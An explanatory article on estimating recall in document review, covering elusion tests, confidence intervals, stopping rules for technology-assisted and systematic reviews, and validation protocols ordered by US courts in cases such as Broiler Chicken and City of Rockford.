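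In an example on the legal news site JD Supra, a lawyer reads a sample of 383 documents. Eight are relevant, and the software had found 6 of them, so estimated recall is 75%, with an interval from 35% to 97%. According to the article, a 5-point margin would require a sample of between 9,500 and 38,000 documents.

Most of the effort is in reading the documents. At about 25 documents an hour, the speed of the TREC reviewers in 2006, a sample of 1,500 takes 60 hours to read and one of 19,250 takes 770.

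The method assumes very little about the search. Nobody needs to have checked the returned documents beforehand, and the sample can include relevant documents missed at any stage, even those that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. The sample also mixes returned and left-out documents, so it is easy to keep the judge from knowing which are which. Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, recommend the method for most final checks.

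### Sampling only the null set

The elusion test puts all of the reading into the documents that the search left out. It is suitable when the overseer already knows how many relevant documents the search found, usually because people have read everything it returned. The estimates are

missed documents = size of the null set × share of the sample that is relevant

recall = found / (found + missed).

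Suppose a search finds 4,000 relevant documents and leaves 95,000 documents unretrieved (the null set). A random sample of 1,500 documents from the null set contains 6 relevant ones, or 0.4%. At that rate, called elusion, the search missed an estimated 380 relevant documents. Estimated recall is therefore 4,000/4,380, or 91%.

e-Discovery Team's *Introducing "ei-Recall"* (2015) describes a simple way to calculate the interval:

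1. Find the exact 95% interval for elusion. For 6 in 1,500, it is 0.15% to 0.87%.
2. Multiply both ends by the size of the null set. The search missed between about 140 and 825 relevant documents.
3. Calculate recall at both ends. With 825 missed, it is 4,000/4,825, or 83%. With 140 missed, it is 4,000/4,140, or 97%.

The 95% confidence applies to recall as well as elusion because the 4,000 is a known count, so recall depends only on the number missed. If the 4,000 were also an estimate, the interval for recall would be too narrow.

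If only 400 of the 5,000 returned documents were relevant and the null-set sample was the same, elusion would still be 0.4% and the estimated number of misses would still be 380. But recall would be 400/780, or 51%, with an interval from 33% to 74%. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that people commonly misread an elusion of 3% as a recall of 97%.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that 0.4% of every sample is relevant.

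| Null-set sample | Relevant in sample | Recall interval if 4,000 found | Recall interval if 400 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 75% to 99% | 23% to 90% |
| 1,500 | 6 | 83% to 97% | 33% to 74% |
| 6,000 | 24 | 88% to 94% | 41% to 62% |
| 24,000 | 96 | 90% to 93% | 46% to 57% |

For the search that found 400, getting within about 5 points of the true recall means reading a quarter of the null set. (The true interval in the last row would be slightly narrower, because the binomial method ignores how much of the null set the judge has already seen.)

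Lawyers often specify an elusion sample by its "95% confidence level and 5% margin of error". That again means 385 documents, but the 5% refers to elusion, and 5% of this null set is 4,750 documents, more than either search found. The actual interval is much narrower when elusion is low, but it is still of little use for estimating recall. If 2 of the 385 documents are relevant, elusion is between 0.06% and 1.9%. With 400 relevant documents found, recall could then be anywhere from 18% to 87%.

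When relevant documents are rare, the elusion test still makes better use of a reader's time than a sample of the whole collection. For the search that found 400 relevant documents, a whole-collection sample of 1,500 would contain about 12 relevant documents, 6 of them found, and the interval for recall would run from 21% to 79%. The elusion test's interval is narrower, 33% to 74%, because it uses the known count of 400 instead of estimating it from 6 documents. For the search that found 4,000, the two methods give almost the same interval, since nearly all of the uncertainty is about how many relevant documents the search missed.

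e-Discovery Team recommends a sample of at least 1,500 in any large case, drawn at the end, when the lawyers have settled what counts as relevant. It also suggests limiting the test to the part of the null set where mistakes are most likely, for instance by leaving out the documents that the software ranked lowest. The overseer must then apply the result only to the part sampled. If 1% of a sample from the 20,000 highest-ranked documents is relevant, that implies 200 misses, not 950. The other 75,000 documents count as containing none, which is an assumption, so the recall figure becomes an upper bound, as it was in STAIRS.

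Some reviews have no verified count of the relevant documents they found, so they estimate recall using the prevalence from an earlier sample. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, an initial sample suggested that 2% of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, were relevant. The review accepted 8,500 documents and left out 491,500. A sample of 1,500 of the documents left out contained 10 relevant ones, which implies that the review missed about 3,300. Estimated recall is (10,000 − 3,300)/10,000, or 67%, and the article gives an interval of 41% to 83%.

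Even this wide interval is too narrow, because it does not include the uncertainty in the estimated total of 10,000. If the initial sample was also 1,500 documents, with 30 relevant, the total could plausibly be 7,000. With the same 3,300 misses, recall would then be 53%.

### When the sample contains nothing relevant

An elusion sample often contains no relevant documents. The formula then gives a recall of 100%, however small the sample was. The rule of three is more useful here because it gives an upper bound on elusion of about 3 divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence.

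The rule follows from the chance of drawing no relevant documents. If elusion is e, a sample of n documents contains none with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest elusion still reasonably compatible with such a sample is the one that makes this probability 5%. For small e, the natural logarithm of (1 − e)ⁿ is close to −ne, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so e is about 3/n.

If a sample of 300 contains no relevant documents, elusion could therefore still be as high as 1%, or 950 missed documents. A search that found 4,000 relevant documents would then have a recall of at least 81%, but one that found 400 could have a recall as low as 30%. These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that recall is lower than the limit, which is the error that matters to the overseer. The two-sided intervals in the table split that risk between the two sides. For them,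 the rule becomes 3.7/n, which lowers the 30% to 26%.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) notes that reporting only a single estimate gives people who test their own searches a perverse incentive to keep the sample small. If elusion (the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant) is 0.4%, a sample of 50 has an 82% chance of containing nothing relevant, which lets the searcher report perfect recall. That chance is 30% with a sample of 300 and 0.2% with a sample of 1,500. Reporting an interval removes the incentive, because the interval for the sample of 50 would include an elusion of 6%.

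The overseer can also use the rule to choose a sample size before a test. If recall is at least 80%, a search that found 400 relevant documents missed at most 100, which is 0.105% of the null set. To show this, the overseer needs a sample of 3/0.00105, or about 2,850 documents, with no relevant ones among them. For the search that found 4,000, a sample of 285 is enough.

Many good searches would fail such a test. If the search that found 400 relevant documents has a true recall of 90%, it missed about 44, and a sample of 2,850 has a 74% chance of containing at least one of them. To avoid rejecting good searches, an overseer needs a larger sample and a rule that tolerates a few misses.

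### Sampling accepted, rejected and unreviewed documents separately

The elusion test cannot detect relevant documents that were missed outside the null set. In a one-phase review, these are the documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, uses a hypothetical review of 5 million documents to illustrate the problem. The overseer takes a separate random sample from each of three groups, called strata. The sample sizes come from a well-known court order.

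| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

Each estimate in the last column is the size of the group multiplied by the share of its sample that was relevant. Recall is the estimate for the accepted documents divided by the total, or 225,000/605,000, which is 37%. An elusion test would count all 250,000 accepted documents as relevant and ignore the rejected ones, which would give a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%.

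The example is extreme, because reviewers would have to be wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected. But a much lower error rate also matters, because the rejected group is so large. If only 5% of the rejected documents were relevant, recall would be 66%, 10 percentage points below the elusion test's figure.

Real reviews have produced large gaps too. ACEDS quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample contained nothing relevant, so the review tool reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had treated each document, and recall was 64%. The study attributes the difference to relevant documents that contract reviewers had read and rejected. Harbison and colleagues found a similar gap, 91% against 55%, in one category of the Irish insurer's files. The ACEDS article's author advises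 plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

A sample of the whole collection would reveal the same mistakes, but a stratified sample can do so with less reading. In the hypothetical review, the stratified sample of 3,000 documents gives an interval for recall of roughly 35% to 40%. A simple random sample of 3,000 from the whole collection would contain only about 150 accepted and 450 rejected documents, and its interval would be roughly 32% to 42%. Stratifying halves the margin here because it puts more reading where it reduces uncertainty most.

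The drawback is that each relevant document from a thinly sampled group has a large effect on the estimate. In the hypothetical review, each one in the never-reviewed sample stands for 2,000 others. The thinly sampled low ranks in the 2010 TREC test had the same effect. From their samples, Cormack and colleagues could estimate the number of relevant documents to within 21% for a topic with about 68,000 of them, but only to within 81% for a topic with about 2,500. A search that found 450 of the relevant documents for the smaller topic could have had a recall anywhere from 10% to 94%.

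### How reliable the intervals are

When the number of relevant documents found is also an estimate, as it is in a stratified sample, the exact method for a single proportion no longer applies. Webber compared nine ways of calculating an approximate interval for recall in this situation and showed that the recall estimate itself can be biased.

In one of Webber's examples, a search returned 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 were relevant, and left out 100,000, of which 3,000 were relevant. True recall is 25%, but if people judge a random sample of 100 documents from each group, the estimate averages 31% over many repetitions. On average, the sample of returned documents contains 50 relevant ones and the sample of omitted documents contains 3, and those counts give the correct estimate of 25%. If the first count stays at 50 but the omitted sample happens to contain no relevant documents, the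 estimate rises to 100%. If it contains 6, the estimate falls only to 14%. The overestimates are larger than the underestimates, so the average is too high. Webber found that the bias is greatest when the sample is small, relevant documents are rare and recall is low, which is when an overseer most needs to know that a search has failed.

The interval that TREC's organizers had used relied on a normal approximation, which assumes that estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve. To test it, Webber simulated 1,000 searches like those in the TREC legal tasks and drew 1,000 samples from each. Intervals that should have contained the true recall 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time. When the null-set sample contained nothing relevant, the method estimated recall at 100% with no margin of error.

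Webber recommends a Bayesian method instead. For each group of documents, a computer uses the sample to calculate the probability of each possible number of relevant documents. It then randomly draws a number for each group according to those probabilities, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average, both in large collections with few relevant documents and in small ones where people had read much of the collection. This average across searches doesn't guarantee 95% for any particular one.

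The better intervals were also wider, spanning 28 percentage points on average in the legal simulations, even though people would have had to judge about 4,000 documents per search. To get the narrowest interval from a fixed amount of reading, Webber suggests devoting about 20% of it to the returned documents and 80% to the null set, though this makes the estimate of precision less accurate.

Webber also recalculated the intervals for TREC's 2009 legal task, the source of the comparison between assisted and manual review. The University of Waterloo's estimated recall on prepay transactions was 77.8%. The normal approximation gives an interval from 49% to an impossible 107%, and Webber's method gives 45% to 93%. On financial forecasts, Waterloo's estimated recall was 86.5%, with a normal interval of 83% to 90%. Webber's method gives a much wider interval, 62% to 88%, because the organizers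 had sampled only a small fraction of the documents that no team returned, and many more relevant ones could have been among the rest.

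## Deciding when a search may stop

A one-time recall test comes after the search ends, but in a one-phase review people must decide after every batch whether to read another. Many teams re-estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their goal.

### Stopping at the first good result

An estimate from a sample can be too high or too low, so a team that keeps testing and stops at the first passing result is more likely to stop when the estimate is too high. Statisticians call this sequential bias.

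Lewis and colleagues give an example with a goal of 50% recall. Suppose a team draws ten relevant documents at random before the review and tracks how many the review has found. Estimated recall reaches 50% when the review finds the fifth. The ten documents divide all the relevant documents, in the order the review would find them, into 11 stretches of equal average length. So when the review finds the fifth, it has found on average only 5/11, or 45%, of all the relevant documents.

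With a goal of 80%, the team would stop at the eighth of the ten sampled documents. Average recall would be 8/11, or 73%, and 68% of such reviews would miss the goal. With 100 sampled documents, average recall would rise to 79%, but 56% of reviews would still miss the goal.

Other teams draw a fresh sample from the null set whenever the review seems finished. They stop if the sample contains nothing relevant, and otherwise add it to the training data and continue. If elusion is 1%, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing nothing relevant. A team that tests ten times while elusion stays near 1% has a 40% chance of drawing at least one such sample. An AI research assistant that checked its work after every round of searching and reported as soon as a check passed would have the same problem.

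One remedy is to plan the number of tests and divide the permitted chance of error among them, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) do in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. To show with 95% confidence that elusion is at most 1%, a single test must sample 299 documents and find none relevant. With ten planned tests, each may be wrong only 0.5% of the time, so each must sample 528 and find none relevant. The guarantee requires the team to fix the possible stopping points before anyone sees the sample's labels, so those labels can't also train the search.

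### Rules based on recent finds

A heuristic stopping rule uses only the documents that people review anyway. The simplest one ends the review after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, such as 50. Another ends it when a batch contains few relevant documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, tested a version that stopped when a batch of 200 contained 20 or fewer relevant documents. This rule is meant to save effort, since at that rate people read at least ten documents for each relevant one they find. But that rate doesn't show how many relevant documents remain.

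Cormack and Grossman designed the knee method for a goal of 70% recall. It uses a bend in the curve of relevant documents found to decide when a review may stop. Suppose the first 2,000 documents reviewed included 800 relevant ones and the next 1,000 included 49. The early rate is 800/2,000, or 0.4. The method adds one to the later count, so the later rate is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The early rate is therefore eight times the later one. Once a review has found at least 150 relevant documents, the required ratio is 6, so this review may stop. If it had found only 50, the required ratio would be 106.

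One heuristic is to stop after reviewing 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found. The rule involves no random sample, but the 2,399 comes from a sample size lawyers once commonly used, which is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points.

A search can stop turning up relevant documents and then start again. In *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) report that they often saw such plateaus in early experiments. They suspect the ranking gets stuck on one kind of document until it happens to find another. A review of the STAIRS collection might likewise run out of documents that mention an "accident" well before it reached those about an "unfortunate situation".

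The gaps between relevant records can be very long. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulations with the screening tool ASReview on five completed reviews. For each simulation, they recorded the longest series of irrelevant records between two relevant ones, which averaged 2% of the collection for one review and 31%, or about 900 records, for another. They also describe a published review of 35,353 records in which the reviewers stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, then later found more relevant studies among the records they hadn't screened.

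Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the returned documents alone can't put any useful limit on the number of relevant documents missed. A heuristic is therefore only as reliable as its assumption about the ranking, usually that relevant documents become steadily rarer further down.

They also calculate the minimum reading required by any method that doesn't rely on such an assumption. Suppose a team wants to rule out 100 or more missed documents in a null set of 95,000. The method may pass a search that missed that many at most 5% of the time, and must pass a search that missed nothing at least 95% of the time. When nothing is missing, any such method must examine at least 855 documents from the null set on average. The rule of three requires a random sample of about 2,850, so another method could save at most about 70% of the reading.

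### Rules that change what people read

An interventional rule changes how the software selects documents so that the review produces evidence about what remains. In Li and Kanoulas's (2020) method, for example, the software draws documents at random, with probabilities that change as the review proceeds, and uses them to estimate how many relevant ones are left. Yang and colleagues point out that such methods make the ranking less effective. Teams also can't use these methods if their commercial software doesn't let them change how it selects documents.

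*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a simpler stopping rule. People review documents in ranked order, then read the rest in random order. After each document, they calculate how likely it would be to find so few relevant ones if recall were still below the target, and they stop when that probability falls below 5%.

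The method can require a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. One of the test collections held 5,999 records, 47 of them relevant. When the review had found 45, recall was 96%, just above the 95% target, and 5,029 records remained. To confirm that the target had been met, the reviewers would have had to rule out the possibility that three or more of those 5,029 were relevant. Even if every record they drew was irrelevant, they would have had to read about 3,200.

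Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated 100 reviews on each of 21 collections. Their method missed the 95% target in 3.3% of cases and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of cases.

They also tested a version without random reading, which treats recent ranked batches as if they were random samples. It missed the target in 1% of cases and saved 17%. This heuristic errs on the side of caution only if the ranked documents are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. That condition could fail if the software ranks a whole group of relevant documents near the bottom.

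Both versions test repeatedly. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they didn't work out the effect of this mathematically, but they consider it a limited concern in practice because the error rates in their simulations were low.

### A stopping point fixed by a random sample

A certification rule uses a random sample to support a stated guarantee. In Lewis and colleagues' rule, people judge random documents from the whole collection until they have a chosen number of relevant ones. The main review then proceeds in any order, with any software, and stops when it has found a set number of the relevant documents from the sample. The people who judge the sample don't do the main review, to avoid biasing it.

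Suppose the sample contains 14 relevant documents and the review stops when it has found all of them. When the review reaches 80% recall, each of the 14 has an 80% chance of having been found. The chance that all 14 have been found is 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.044. The review will stop before 80% recall less than 5% of the time, so we can have 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. Thirteen documents would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is about 0.055.

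At a prevalence of 1%, it takes about 1,400 random documents to find 14 relevant ones. At 0.25%, it takes about 5,600.

A larger sample lets the review stop before finding every sampled document. The stopping numbers in the table come from Lewis and colleagues, and each gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Stop when the review has found | Average recall at that point | Random documents to judge at 1% prevalence |
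|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

With 50 sampled documents, a team that stopped as soon as its estimated recall reached 80% would stop after finding the 40th. The rule requires five more to allow for chance. The team can check its count as often as it likes, because the calculation already covers the whole review up to the 45th find. When it stops, it will have found 90% of the sample, but it can claim only that recall is at least 80%.

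Judging a larger sample often reduces total reading. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 160,000 news articles. In one category, where about 3% of articles were relevant, the worst of 100 trials with a sample of 14 required reading 152,324 articles, almost the whole collection. A sample of 129 required the least reading in the worst case. But in a category where only 0.24% of articles were relevant, the smallest sample required the least reading, because each additional relevant article in the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones.

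Small samples are also sensitive to mistakes. If someone wrongly marks one of the 14 documents as relevant, the review may continue almost to the end of the collection before it reaches that document.

Lewis and colleagues also examined earlier certification rules and found that stopping at the first passing estimate failed, as did repeatedly sampling the null set. The "countdown" method estimates the total number of relevant documents from an initial sample and stops when the review has found that many, or a set share of them. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen worked through a case with 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, an initial sample of 1,000 and a goal of 95% recall. The review would stop before reaching that goal 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, the estimated total would be so high that people would read every document.

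Cormack and Grossman's Target rule was the only earlier rule whose guarantee held. It stops a review after finding all of ten randomly drawn relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman claimed 70% recall with 95% confidence, and Lewis and colleagues found that the rule supports slightly more than 74%.

### How the rules compare

Repke and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, replaying 81 completed reviews, mostly of medical and scientific literature, with 15 stopping methods. The table shows some results for a target of 80% recall. Extra reading is the share of documents still unread at 80% recall that people would have read before stopping. A negative figure means that reviews stopped too early on average.

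| Rule | Stopped short of 80% | Average recall | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen | 0% | 98% | 23% |
| Lewis and colleagues | 1% | 97% | 42% |
| QuantCI (Yang and colleagues) | 3% | 96% | 25% |
| Curve fitted to the finds | 32% | 76% | 35% |
| Countdown from an initial sample | 45% | 79% | 8% |
| Point process | 58% | 52% | 10% |
| S-CAL | 100% | 26% | −11% |

QuantCI adds up the software's probabilities of relevance, as the TREC teams did in 2010, and stops the search only when the lower end of a margin of error reaches the target. The figure for Lewis and colleagues' rule doesn't include the work needed to find the sampled documents. Repke and colleagues put that work at reading about 300 randomly chosen documents on average.

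Rules that stop a search after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row have no recall target, and their average recall was only 34%. At least a tenth of those runs found almost nothing, which suggests that some stopped during the initial random sample of 500, before the ranking began. A real team would be unlikely to stop then. The knee method averaged 90% recall, but a tenth of its runs ended at 36% or below.

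Repke and colleagues conclude that only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule is safe. Müller-Hansen is an author of both papers, as the later one discloses. The simulations replayed a fixed order of documents, so they evidently tested the version without random reading. Its record is very good. It missed no targets in this test, though it had missed some in 2020.

Other tests have produced different results for some of the methods. A point-process rule, or counting-process rule, models how the rate of finds declines and extrapolates it to the unread documents. *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2023) found that such a rule met its target on every topic in six medical, legal and news collections. However, the rule required a lot of reading. On the TREC legal collection, with a target of 90%, people had to read 42.5% of the documents.

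Adding a classifier's predictions for the unread documents cut that to 8.8%, with 97% recall. But the classifier had to account for how rare relevant documents were. Without that adjustment, average recall fell to 79%, and the rule missed the 90% target on every legal topic.

Results for S-CAL differ even more. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), it exceeded 90% recall with the number of reviewed documents fixed at 2,000. S-CAL normally chooses which documents people review, so replaying it on documents ordered by other software may not have been a fair test.

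A rule that works well in one evaluation may fail with another ranking or collection. So may rules that software learns from past reviews, such as the reinforcement-learning method in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025). That method compared well with other rules on six standard collections, but a new review may not resemble them.

### Guidance for systematic reviews

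Official guidance has lagged behind practice. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) examined the main documents. Version 6.4 of the Cochrane handbook described ranked screening but did not recommend stopping early. The search guidance of the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews in social policy, didn't mention stopping. The PRISMA reporting standard called for details of automation tools, but not for reasons for stopping.

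Callaghan and colleagues recommend that a stopping rule let users set a recall target and show how confident they can be of having reached it. The rule should also not depend on a setting that users could choose correctly only if they already knew the outcome. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row fails all three requirements. They think teams that stop for lack of time or money should still report the risk of having missed studies.

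Many published reviews provide much less. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had excluded records without human screening. Of these, 57 did not state a stopping rule, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations of the exclusions. This is partly because of the software. According to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews*, most ready-to-use tools have no built-in stopping rule, and researchers still don't agree on which rule to use.

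A stopping rule can also affect the search that comes before it. In *Comparing the performance of narrow vs. broad search strategies*, Swab (2026) found that a time-based rule greatly increased the workload when the initial search was broad. Callaghan and colleagues warn that reviewers may narrow their searches to keep screening manageable. Any studies lost that way are outside the collection, so the stopping rule can't account for them.

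### When a cheap rule is good enough

Low cost is a strong argument for heuristics. In the 450 simulated reviews by Yang and colleagues, the knee method cost on average 2.4 times the theoretical minimum for 90% recall, including the cost of continuing to 90% when the method stopped too early. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule without random reading cost 17 times the minimum.

Yang and colleagues also tried random sampling in one category where only 0.21% of documents were relevant, so finding 20 relevant ones would take about 9,400 random documents. Sampling located the stopping point more accurately than the heuristics, but its total cost was usually higher, except at a target of 90%, where it was similar or lower.

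High recall may also be unnecessary for the decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested rules that stop once the studies found contain enough information for a decision about a diagnostic test, in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. The rules greatly reduced the reading and in most cases led to conclusions consistent with those from all the evidence. Kempny and colleagues add that human screeners make mistakes too, so missing one or two studies among thousands may be acceptable.

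These are good reasons to use a heuristic when a miss would do little harm or later studies are unlikely to change the answer. They don't help an overseer who has to rely on a claim that nothing relevant exists, since a single missed document could disprove it. A heuristic's average performance also gives little assurance about a single review, because reviews that stop on a plateau look finished to the people doing them.

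A heuristic can still help a team decide when to test. The team reads until it rarely finds relevant documents, then draws one random sample from the null set and accepts the result. If it wants the option of a second test, it should plan for that from the start. With two planned tests, each using a fresh sample and allowing a 2.5% chance of error, each sample needs 368 documents to show that elusion is at most 1%, compared with 299 for a single test.

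## Validation protocols in American courts

A recall test that satisfies the team that ran a search may not convince anyone else. In American civil lawsuits, the producing party searches its own files, and its opponent must decide whether to believe the result without seeing those files. To settle the resulting disputes, judges and lawyers write protocols that set out how a party must search and how it must validate the search by testing how much it found.

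### A reasonable search, not a perfect one

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each discovery response, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case, considering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents matter, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Neither rule sets a recall percentage.

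The burden of proof depends on what the parties dispute. The producing party must search reasonably, but courts usually let it choose the method because it knows its files best. An opponent who wants to investigate the search often has to point to a specific problem first. A producing party that calls a test too expensive may have to prove the expense.

Courts disagree about whether validation is required. The Sedona Conference describes an antitrust case, *In re Diisocyanates*, in which the special master, a court-appointed expert overseeing discovery, held that a reasonable inquiry using TAR includes validation. In a 2014 case against the City of Los Angeles, the court held that a requesting party who wanted validation would have to share its cost.

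A trade-secrets case in Delaware, whose state courts have a similar proportionality rule, shows what can happen without a test. According to *Order Adopting Special Discovery Magistrate's Report* (Laster and Emory, 2025), Toku sued a competitor, LiquiFi, which reviewed more than 12,000 documents that its chosen searches had returned and produced 332. Toku wanted LiquiFi to use more search terms and an earlier start date. LiquiFi sampled documents from the earlier period that matched Toku's terms, found fewer than 1% relevant, and declined to search that period.

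The judge, Travis Laster, appointed Tara Emory, a lawyer who had co-led the drafting of the Sedona Conference's TAR primer, to help resolve the dispute. LiquiFi's new lawyers agreed with Toku on which topics to search for, then combined tested search terms with TAR. They produced 8,267 relevant documents. Samples of the unreviewed documents indicated recall of 88% to 98%, and Emory concluded that the first production had contained less than 4% of the relevant documents. Both sides' original search terms had worked about as well as picking documents at random. The court therefore denied Toku's request to impose its own terms, although Toku had been right that the first production was deficient.

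### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A detailed court protocol comes from an antitrust case over the sale of chicken. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, set rules for every party. The special master was Maura Grossman, Cormack's co-author in the studies of assisted review. The order works as follows:

1. **The producing party discloses its method.** If it uses TAR, it names the software and vendor, describes in general terms how it will train the software, and lists the categories of documents it will include and exclude and its quality checks. The other side has seven days to raise concerns or suggest training examples. A party that uses keywords proposes a list, including known synonyms. If it rejects its opponent's additions, it must support the objection, for example with estimates of how many relevant and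 irrelevant documents they would bring in.
2. **It completes the review.** Validation starts once the producing party reasonably believes it has found substantially all of the relevant documents that aren't privileged.
3. **It draws random samples.** The sizes depend on whether it used TAR, as the table shows.
4. **A lawyer who knows the case judges the samples blind.** The producing party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of their group or earlier coding, so that neither can influence the decisions. The lawyer may have worked on the original review.
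5. **The producing party reports the results.** It gives its opponent and the special master a list showing each sampled document's group and the lawyer's decision. It also hands over every relevant, non-privileged document in the sample that it had not already identified for production.
6. **The two sides discuss whether the review is finished.** If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can take the matter to the judge.

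| Group | Sample after TAR | Sample after manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Read and rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Never read, because TAR excluded them | 2,000 | None |

Manual review has to pass the same test, which makes sense because human reviewers miss many relevant documents. The producing party then calculates recall from the separate samples, as in the earlier example of a 5-million-document review.

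According to the order, a recall estimate of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review may be adequate below that range or inadequate above it, depending on what it missed. The review must continue if the samples indicate that the party has yet to find a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates of what it already has.

Suppose two reviews each have an estimated recall of 75%, and each validation sample contains 60 missed documents. In the first, all 60 are copies of price lists that the requesting party already has, so further review would add little. In the second, several are messages in which competitors discuss cutting production, so that review should probably continue despite the same estimated recall. The requesting party can make this argument because the order entitles it to read the missed documents.

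The protocol also has weaknesses. It treats the collection as complete, so the recall figure leaves out anything that keywords or other filters removed beforehand. The requesting party doesn't receive the sampled documents that the lawyer judged irrelevant, so it can't check those decisions. The order also doesn't require a confidence interval or adjust for the chance of a lucky result when a party repeats the test.

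The special master in *Diisocyanates* dealt with the first of these weaknesses. The defendants had used search terms before TAR, and he called it "plainly unreasonable" to calculate recall for the TAR stage alone. By the time they stopped, their recall rates for the search terms and TAR ranged from 74% to 89%, which he accepted as reasonable. He still made some defendants continue because 15% and 19% of the documents in their latest batches were relevant, and the case depended on piecing together circumstantial evidence. They had to continue at least until that share fell to 10% and the newly found documents were of little value. He did not require them to recheck documents that reviewers had rejected, though he acknowledged that leaving these out could make recall look higher.

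### City of Rockford and the null set

In August 2018, another magistrate judge in the same Illinois district had to decide whether a party that searches by keyword must sample its null set. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a case about the price of the drug Acthar, the parties had agreed on how to negotiate the search terms but not on what should happen after the documents were handed over.

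The defendants proposed that if the plaintiffs reasonably believed certain categories of documents were missing, the two sides would discuss adding search terms. The plaintiffs would have had to work out what was missing from files they couldn't see. The plaintiffs proposed instead that the defendants review for relevance a random sample of about 2,400 documents that matched no search term, enough for 95% confidence and a 2-point margin of error. The defendants would hand over any relevant documents, and the parties would then discuss whether to change the search terms.

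In *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018), Judge Iain Johnston chose the plaintiffs' proposal to randomly sample the null set, the documents that a search does not return. He reasoned that every keyword search misses relevant documents and that a random sample can estimate how many. Users of technology-assisted review already sampled their null sets, and the defendants gave no reason why keyword searchers couldn't do the same.

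The defendants objected only to the cost and burden, and they offered no evidence of either. Johnston expected the sample to be small for a case that probably involved millions of documents. The potential damages were huge, and the defendants held most of the relevant information. If the plaintiffs wanted more searching after the sample, he would weigh the costs again and might consider making the plaintiffs pay for it.

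This test is much weaker than the Broiler Chicken protocol. It has no recall calculation, blind review or sample of documents that reviewers rejected, and its 2-point margin applies to elusion, not recall. It is useful mainly because it gives the plaintiffs examples of what the search missed, which they can use to suggest better terms.

Other courts have accepted less. In a 2022 South Dakota case, the court considered how many of the last 2,000 documents reviewed were relevant, along with other factors, and decided that further review would be disproportionate.

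### When the reported figures are wrong

An opponent can also check the arithmetic. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the parties had agreed that TAR must reach an estimated recall of at least 75%, and should go higher if reasonable extra training could achieve that with reasonable precision. One business day before the production deadline, a defendant reported 85% recall and 58% precision, along with the underlying sample figures that the protocol required. The plaintiffs used those figures to calculate a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 16.7%, and the defendant admitted its mistake.

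The search had therefore been more complete than reported, but the production contained far more irrelevant documents. Every 100 relevant documents come with about 72 irrelevant ones at 58% precision, and with about 500 at 16.7%. The plaintiffs received millions of irrelevant documents, and their 70 lawyers could not finish reading by the deadline. The defendant argued that the plaintiffs had asked for high recall without focusing on precision. The court disagreed because the protocol mentioned both, and it gave the plaintiffs more time.

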